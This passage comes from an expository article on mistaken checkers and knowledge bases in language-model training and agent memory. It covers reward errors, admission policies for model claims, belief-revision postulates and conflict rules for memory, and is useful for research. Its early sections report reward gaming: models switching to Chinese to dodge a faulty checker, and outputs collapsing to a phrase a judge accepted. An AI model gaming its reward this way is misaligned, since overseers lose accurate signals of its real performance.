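When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right value, the checker made fewer mistakes at first. But the models trained on it did worse, probably because it pushed them to overestimate or underestimate. A fault also has no effect if the model never triggers it. One model that had already been trained to follow instructions learned almost normally because it never wrote "python", which would have triggered the fault.

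Models usually found ways to avoid systematic false rejections. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to reply in Chinese. A chatbot trained with a checker that mistranslates exceptions might similarly learn to omit exceptions from its answers.

An outdated register is harder to get around, because it rejects the right answer however the model phrases it and accepts a specific wrong one. The closest parallel is training on wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang found that models trained on wrong answers to mathematics problems did 8–10% worse than models trained on right ones (*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026). Human annotators' real mistakes lowered accuracy by 5–12% when the task was turning questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang also found that earlier studies, which reported much smaller losses, had included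 right answers among the supposedly wrong ones.

Average accuracy can hide the errors a model learns from a mistaken checker. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that Zhu and Kang's models lost only 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong. If 2% of a company register is out of date, the loss might be too small to notice, even though the model has learned the wrong name for each of those companies.

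Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends more on whether a model can learn to reproduce an error than on how common the error is. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics. The experiments described here checked outputs with unit tests and answer keys, so their figures may not apply to a solver with a knowledge base.

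### Signs of a mistaken checker

The clearest warning sign is a training reward that rises while a trusted measure falls. Plesner and colleagues saw this when the reward came from a small language model, Qwen3-4B, that judged whether programs would pass their tests. It accepted over 90% of the correct programs but also too many wrong ones. The reward kept rising while performance on the real tests peaked at 0.70 and then fell to 0.65. With the real tests as the reward, performance reached 0.90.

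Another sign is that the model's outputs suddenly become uniform. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted.

Neither sign would reveal one outdated register entry, but a symbolic checker can identify the entries behind each rejection. A designer could count how often each entry appears and look for cases where many samples agree on the same alternative. If all eight answers name Lee, every reward is 0, so the model learns nothing from the question under this training method. Some training programs therefore discard such groups, but they should log them first, because a unanimous group that conflicts with a single entry is a good candidate for review.

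Unanimous samples from one model are still weak evidence that the entry is wrong, because a model that has learned a false fact will repeat it every time. Suppose half of the generator's 10% error rate comes from such fixed mistakes and translation errors are random. With the earlier figures for the register and the rule, even unlimited agreement among the samples raises the probability that the register is wrong to only about 29%, far less than agreement among three independent generators would. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model's most common answer was wrong on 26% of the questions in one mathematics test and 73% in a harder one.

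The checker's mistakes also cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between checking errors on eight answers to the same question, though some of this correlation may come from the question's difficulty. By the standard formula for clustered samples, an auditor learns about as much from those eight verdicts as from 1.7 verdicts on separate questions. An auditor can therefore estimate a checker's error rate better by sampling many questions than by sampling many answers to a few.

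Using a trusted checker occasionally can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues used one every tenth step, which brought models trained with milder faults close to normal performance. With the "python" fault, they needed it every second step. For Acme, a trusted checker would have to draw on a source other than the register, such as the board secretary.

Disagreements between the generator and the register are also easier to find early in training. Once the model has learned to name Dana, the contradictions stop and the approval rate rises, which looks like progress. A developer who keeps a copy of the model from before training can ask both versions the same questions and review the answers that changed to match the register.

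## Should a model's claims be allowed to change the knowledge base?

A checker doesn't have to store every claim it approves, and it can keep a record of claims it rejects. *How LLM Agents Reshape Financial Knowledge Graphs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates three decisions that are easy to confuse. *Verification* determines whether the evidence supports a claim, *reconciliation* determines whether two records concern the same thing, and *admission* determines whether a proposed change should enter the shared knowledge base. In the paper's example, Apple's announcement confirms a dividend of $0.25 per share, and an issuer number shows that two records refer to the same company. Separate rules determine whether the dividend enters the graph.

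A logical check can't determine whether a model's claim should be added to the knowledge base. If the knowledge base already entails the claim, storing it adds no information. The claims worth storing are those it doesn't entail, such as Lee's appointment at Acme, and the checker can only classify these as undecided or as conflicting with existing entries. Any reason to add them has to come from outside the check, for example from a document, a person or the source's past accuracy.

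### Four admission policies

The strictest policy is never to admit a generator's claims, so that only an operator or an official source can change an entry. The knowledge base then stays independent of the models it tests, so its agreement with a model is real evidence. This policy suits an airline's refund rules, because nothing a chatbot writes can change what the airline decided. It works less well for an entry recording who runs Acme, which can go out of date. When Hall and colleagues' checker rejected 40 of GPT-5.5's answers, 37 of those answers were right. A company that never admits such claims should at least log them, or it will lose its best clues to errors in its own records.

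Human review lets a company use those clues. KARMA, a system for biomedical graphs that Zhang and colleagues describe, scores each proposed fact and can send conflicts to an expert. A reviewer can consult evidence that neither the generator nor the knowledge base contains, for example by calling Acme's board secretary. The main risk is having too many claims to review. If each call costs $20, checking 500 claims a day by phone costs $10,000, and a hurried reviewer may start to approve nearly everything. Reviewing only the conflicts is cheaper, but it lets in false claims about subjects that the knowledge base doesn't cover.

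A third policy admits claims provisionally, with a record of their source. *MoM* (2026) presents a memory for language-model agents that keeps one current value for each question, along with every displaced value and its source. Each new observation triggers an operation such as accepting it, contesting the current value or settling an earlier dispute. At Acme, the program could contest the entry, so that Dana remains the current answer and Lee is listed as an unresolved alternative. If the program later accepts Lee by mistake, an operator can restore Dana, which would be impossible if the program had overwritten the entry. However, another program may retrieve "Lee is chief executive" without its provisional status and treat it as established. A cautious designer would not let a program approve or reject other claims based on a provisional entry alone.

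Admitting claims automatically is the fastest policy. It works well when the source decides the fact, as when users state which language they prefer, or when errors do little harm and are soon corrected. Some systems still test each change before storing it. For example, Quipu, also in Zhang and colleagues' survey, checks a proposed change against the graph's rules and explains any refusal so the agent can revise it and try again. Agents used this feedback to fix violations of rules about labels and vocabulary. But a false claim can obey every rule. For instance, "Dana has left and Lee is chief executive" would be consistent with Acme's rules even if Dana were still in office.

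### How an error becomes its own evidence

Suppose Dana still runs Acme, but a chatbot confuses Acme with another firm and names Lee as Acme's head. A program stores this claim in the knowledge base next to the register entry. A second chatbot looks up Acme there, finds the claim and also names Lee. A third repeats the second one's answer.

The checker now has three claims that contradict the register, but all three come from one mistake, so they are no stronger evidence than the first alone. If the program treats them as independent and replaces the entry, the checker will approve "Lee" and reject "Dana" from then on, and someone could mistake each approval for further confirmation.

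Some designs make this loop more likely. *MemGuard* (2026) describes an agent memory that settles conflicts between records using several criteria, including a verifier's verdict and how often the agent has used each record. A false record that the agent retrieves often could therefore gain an advantage over the correct one. In CoEvoKG, another system in Zhang and colleagues' survey, evidence from successful searches enters the graph that later generates training tasks and rewards. An error in that evidence could affect what the model learns next.

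Recording each claim's sources can break the loop. In an assumption-based truth maintenance system, the label of the claim about Lee would hold one set of assumptions, {G, T}, where G means that the first generator is right and T that its translation is faithful. The second chatbot's answer depends on the stored claim and on the chatbot having read it correctly (G₂), which gives {G, T, G₂}. The system deletes this set because it contains {G, T}, so the repeated answer adds no support. A chatbot that had used its own source would add a separate set, such as {G₂, T₂}.

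This works only for links that somebody has recorded. If a website copies the false entry and a new model learns it from there, the model's answer will look independent.

Removing an error also requires removing what people or programs derived from it. MemoRepair, also described by Zhang and colleagues, uses recorded dependencies to find and withdraw the summaries and stored outputs that relied on a corrected record. It then rebuilds selected ones from the remaining evidence. If a repair fails, everything that depends on it stays unavailable.

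### What repeated revision adds

A knowledge base that admits claims will change many times, but the AGM postulates mostly concern a single revision. As Friedman and Halpern point out in *Belief Revision*, a revision uses a ranking of scenarios to choose the new beliefs, but the theory doesn't say how to rank the scenarios afterwards, so the next revision has no ranking to use.

*An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (2023) recounts how Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl addressed this in 1997 by revising *belief states*, which include the ranking as well as the beliefs. They proposed four more postulates. In the table, the checker receives claim α and then claim β.

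| Postulate | In symbols | What it means for a checker |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If β entails α, then (K ∗ α) ∗ β = K ∗ β | A more specific claim makes the earlier one redundant. "Lee holds a senior post" has no effect once "Lee is chief executive" arrives. |
| DP2 | If β entails ¬α, then (K ∗ α) ∗ β = K ∗ β | A claim that contradicts the earlier one cancels it completely. |
| DP3 | If K ∗ β entails α, then (K ∗ α) ∗ β entails α | If β alone would lead the checker to believe α, receiving α first doesn't prevent this. |
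| DP4 | If K ∗ β does not entail ¬α, then (K ∗ α) ∗ β does not entail ¬α | If β alone would leave α possible, receiving α first doesn't rule α out. |

DP2 protects Acme from temporary mistakes. If the checker accepts that Lee is chief executive and then learns that this is false, it returns to its original beliefs, including that Dana runs Acme and may sign contracts. But DP2 can also remove too much. Suppose the checker first accepts the single claim "Lee is chief executive and lives in Toronto", and then learns only that Lee is not chief executive. The correction contradicts the combined claim, so the checker must also drop the Toronto address. If it had received the two claims separately, it could have kept the address.

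According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea behind the postulates is that revising by α should not change the order among the scenarios in which α is true, or among those in which it is false. The two groups can still move relative to each other. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, compare three ways of moving them:

- *Conditioning* deletes every scenario in which the claim is false.
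- *Lexicographic revision* moves every scenario in which the claim is true ahead of all the others.
- *Minimal revision* moves only the most plausible of those scenarios to the front.

Suppose the checker starts with four scenarios, from most to least plausible: Dana alone is chief executive, Lee alone, both, neither. Three claims then arrive, and the checker uses lexicographic revision:

1. "Dana is chief executive." The order becomes Dana alone, both, Lee alone, neither.
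2. "Lee is chief executive." The order becomes both, Lee alone, Dana alone, neither.
3. "Acme has one chief executive at a time." The order becomes Lee alone, Dana alone, neither, both.

The checker concludes that Lee alone runs Acme. The same three claims can lead to other conclusions in a different order.

| Order of the claims | Lexicographic revision | Minimal revision |
|---|---|---|
| Dana first, then Lee and the rule in either order | Lee alone | Lee alone |
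| Lee first, then Dana and the rule in either order | Dana alone | Dana alone |
| The rule, then Dana, then Lee | Both | Lee alone |
| The rule, then Lee, then Dana | Both | Dana alone |

Any two of the three claims can be true together, but not all three. Lexicographic revision gives up the oldest claim, whatever the initial ranking. In this example, minimal revision always selects the name that arrived last. Both methods satisfy all four Darwiche–Pearl postulates, so the postulates allow the order of arrival to determine who is recorded as running Acme. Conditioning fails on these claims because the third rules out the last remaining scenario.

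Jin and Thielscher, in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, show that the postulates are too permissive in another way, because they allow an agent to lose everything it has recently learned as soon as a new fact contradicts one of its beliefs. Minimal revision can cause this loss. Suppose the checker believes that Dana runs Acme and has no opinion on whether Acme has an office in Ottawa. It learns that the office exists, and then that Lee now runs Acme. Before these reports, the scenarios in which Lee runs Acme were equally plausible with and without the office. The first report raised the plausibility of only the best scenario with an office, in which Dana is in charge, so the second report leaves the checker with no opinion about Ottawa. Jin and Thielscher add an independence postulate to prevent such losses and prove that it is compatible with the others.

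### Do repeated revisions lead to the truth?

The postulates are meant to ensure consistency, but a consistent checker can still be wrong. According to Kelly (1998), nobody had previously asked whether the rules for rational revision were good at finding the truth. Kelly studied several proposed methods of repeated revision and found that their ability to reach true beliefs depends heavily on their details.

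*Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2014) compares the three methods above. In its model, a learner receives an endless series of reports and succeeds if, after finitely many changes of mind, it settles on the true scenario for good. A method is *universal* if it can succeed on every problem that any method could solve. If every report is true and every true statement the learner can observe eventually appears, then conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal, provided that the designer chooses a suitable initial ranking, but minimal revision is not.

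Their counterexample applies to Acme. Suppose each report names one person, Dana or Lee, as chief executive, and the initial ranking is "Dana alone", "Lee alone", "both". If the two hold the post jointly, reports naming each of them will arrive. Lexicographic revision reaches "both" after one report naming each. Minimal revision switches between "Dana alone" and "Lee alone" whenever the name changes and never reaches "both". Ranking "both" first doesn't solve the problem, because if Dana is the only chief executive, reports naming Dana will never move "both" out of first place.

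Minimal revision does better when reports can also be negative, such as "Lee is not chief executive". Baccini and colleagues prove that it can then solve any problem with finitely many scenarios, for example by starting with all of them equally plausible. But this guarantee fails if some reports are false, even if later reports correct every error. Suppose Dana alone runs Acme, and the checker receives these reports:

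1. "Lee is chief executive" (false).
2. "Dana is not chief executive" (false).
3. "Dana is chief executive" (true).
4. "Lee is not chief executive" (true, and repeated forever).

If the four scenarios were equally plausible at the start, minimal revision ends with a permanent tie between "Dana alone" and "neither", losing the true report about Dana. Conditioning fails sooner, because the first false report deletes the true scenario for good.

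Lexicographic revision handles this case correctly. Baltag and colleagues prove that it remains universal if there are finitely many errors and a later report corrects each one, because a correction completely cancels the error's effect on the ranking.

A generator may repeat the same mistake indefinitely, or make one that nobody ever corrects. A checker that uses lexicographic revision always accepts the latest claim, so a source that repeats a false claim after each correction can keep the checker from settling on the truth. In *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations*, Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern (1998) argue against always believing what one observes and propose a model of revision for noisy observations.

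An interested party can also mislead a checker using only true reports. Suppose Dana and Lee run Acme jointly, but all the reports come from Lee's office, and each one says that Lee is chief executive. With the ranking above, lexicographic revision settles on "Lee alone". The completeness condition fails because no report mentions Dana. Checking each claim for accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, though seeking reports from another source might.

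Even when all the conditions hold, the theorems guarantee only that the learner will eventually reach the truth. They put no limit on how long this takes, and the learner may never be able to tell that it has done so.

### Could a language model do the revising?

A language model could read a new claim and decide how to change the knowledge base without a formal ranking. *AGM-Bench* tested seven models against several AGM postulates and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates in 2,400 artificial belief-revision scenarios. All seven usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they systematically changed more than they needed to and gave up unrelated beliefs. Under repeated revision, they kept information that had been withdrawn and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. At Acme, a model might keep the belief that Dana may sign contracts after losing the only reason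 for it, or drop the airline's refund policy.

The reasoning models in the test, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. Both are now old, so current models may do considerably better.

Newer tests have found related problems. *DeltaLogic* (2026) makes a small change to the premises of a logic problem and asks again. Some of the small models it tested kept the old answer when it no longer held, while others became uncertain or changed answers that should have stayed the same. *STALE* (2026) covers 400 situations in which new information makes an assistant's memory out of date without saying so. Models that recognized an outdated memory did not always act on the update, and questions that assumed the old information often misled them, as "Which contracts does Dana need to sign as chief executive?" might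 after Lee's appointment. Models had particular difficulty with changes that should spread to other beliefs. Results improved substantially when the effects of a new fact were worked out while storing it, rather than while answering a question.

A designer can also test whether a model's conclusions depend on the order of the evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) places one strong piece of evidence at different points in an otherwise identical text and compares the model's probabilities.

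An older idea was to correct the generator itself by *model editing*, which changes a model's internal weights so that it gives a new answer to a question. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats this as belief revision and lists 12 open problems. One is that an edit usually comes without a source or evidence. The instruction to complete "The Space Needle is in" with "London" doesn't show whether the tower has moved or someone has made a mistake. Another is that an edit can have several possible consequences. If a model is edited to say that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it is unclear whether it should then say that both are American, Canadian or something else.

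Hase and colleagues also trained a small language model on sentences generated from Wikidata facts and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to calculate the exact probability that each related fact should have after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these. Today's models and editing methods may come closer, but an edited model still lacks the list of reasons that a separate knowledge base can keep for an operator to inspect.

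### Fixed rules for conflicting memories

Agent memory systems often use a simple rule to choose between conflicting records. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026) identifies four such rules in existing systems. They would work as follows in the Acme case.

| Rule | Who is chief executive? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The latest record wins | Lee, if that claim arrived last | A late mistake replaces a well-sourced fact |
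| The record with the most evidence wins | Whoever has the higher confidence score | A confident error wins |
| Wait for confirmation | Undecided until the board secretary replies | Somebody has to reply |
| Follow a written policy | Dana, if the policy ranks the register above chatbots | A bad policy repeats the same mistake |

Wang's system, TOKI, supports all four rules and always keeps the losing record, along with its source and the rule that decided the conflict. It can also use a language model as a judge. Wang lists three problems with such judges in other memory systems. The model may pick a different winner when given the same conflict again, simultaneous updates can corrupt the confidence scores, and the program may permanently lose the record it overwrites. Every other system in Wang's comparison that used a language-model judge when storing facts had at least one of these problems.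 To prevent the first problem, TOKI logs each verdict for reuse. This makes a decision repeatable and reversible, but the decision may still be wrong.

TOKI's definition of a contradiction is also narrower than a solver's. Two records conflict if they give different values for the same property of the same subject at overlapping times. In Wang's example, a record listing penicillin as Alice's medication conflicts with one listing amoxicillin, although a patient can take more than one medicine. Under this definition, a joint appointment at Acme would count as a contradiction even if the company's rules allowed it. The definition would also exclude the conflict between the register and the payroll list, which appears only when a program applies the rule that the chief executive must be on the payroll.

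Rules of this kind can do well on tests. Reddy and Challaram tested one in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026, originally titled *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*), using FactConsolidation, the same benchmark of numbered facts that He and colleagues used to test their dependency map. GPT-4o-mini got 67.2% of the simpler questions right when it answered directly from the retrieved facts, and 78.0% when it first listed the relevant facts and a fixed program then picked the newest. The fixed rule contributed little to this gain, since accuracy was already 76.0% when the model itself picked the newest fact from the list. Most of the gain therefore came from separating the search for relevant facts from the choice among them, or from other differences between the two setups. On a different test, with 45 questions about changing information in long chat histories, the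 new method got 26 right and the direct method 29, a difference that could easily be chance.

FactConsolidation also can't show whether "the latest record wins" is a good rule for a company, because the benchmark defines the latest statement as correct. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, wrote a program that follows this rule without learning or a language model, and it answered 80.25% of the benchmark's 800 questions correctly. Many of the later statements are deliberately false. For example, one list first gives the capital of India as New Delhi and later as Grosseto, a town in Italy. For 67 questions, including one that depends on India's capital, the official answer relies on a statement that the list had since replaced, so a system that strictly follows the benchmark's own rule is marked wrong. A high score mostly shows that a system accepts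 whatever it was told last, as the Success postulate requires.

When two records conflict, keeping both and allowing the agent to abstain may be safer than picking one before verification. *StateFuse* (2026) found this in a simulated agent task, where the advantage came from making the conflict visible rather than from choosing better answers. The agent then has to ask somebody which record is right, and language models did worst at seeking clarification in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), which tested conflicts that an agent can't resolve from its memory alone.
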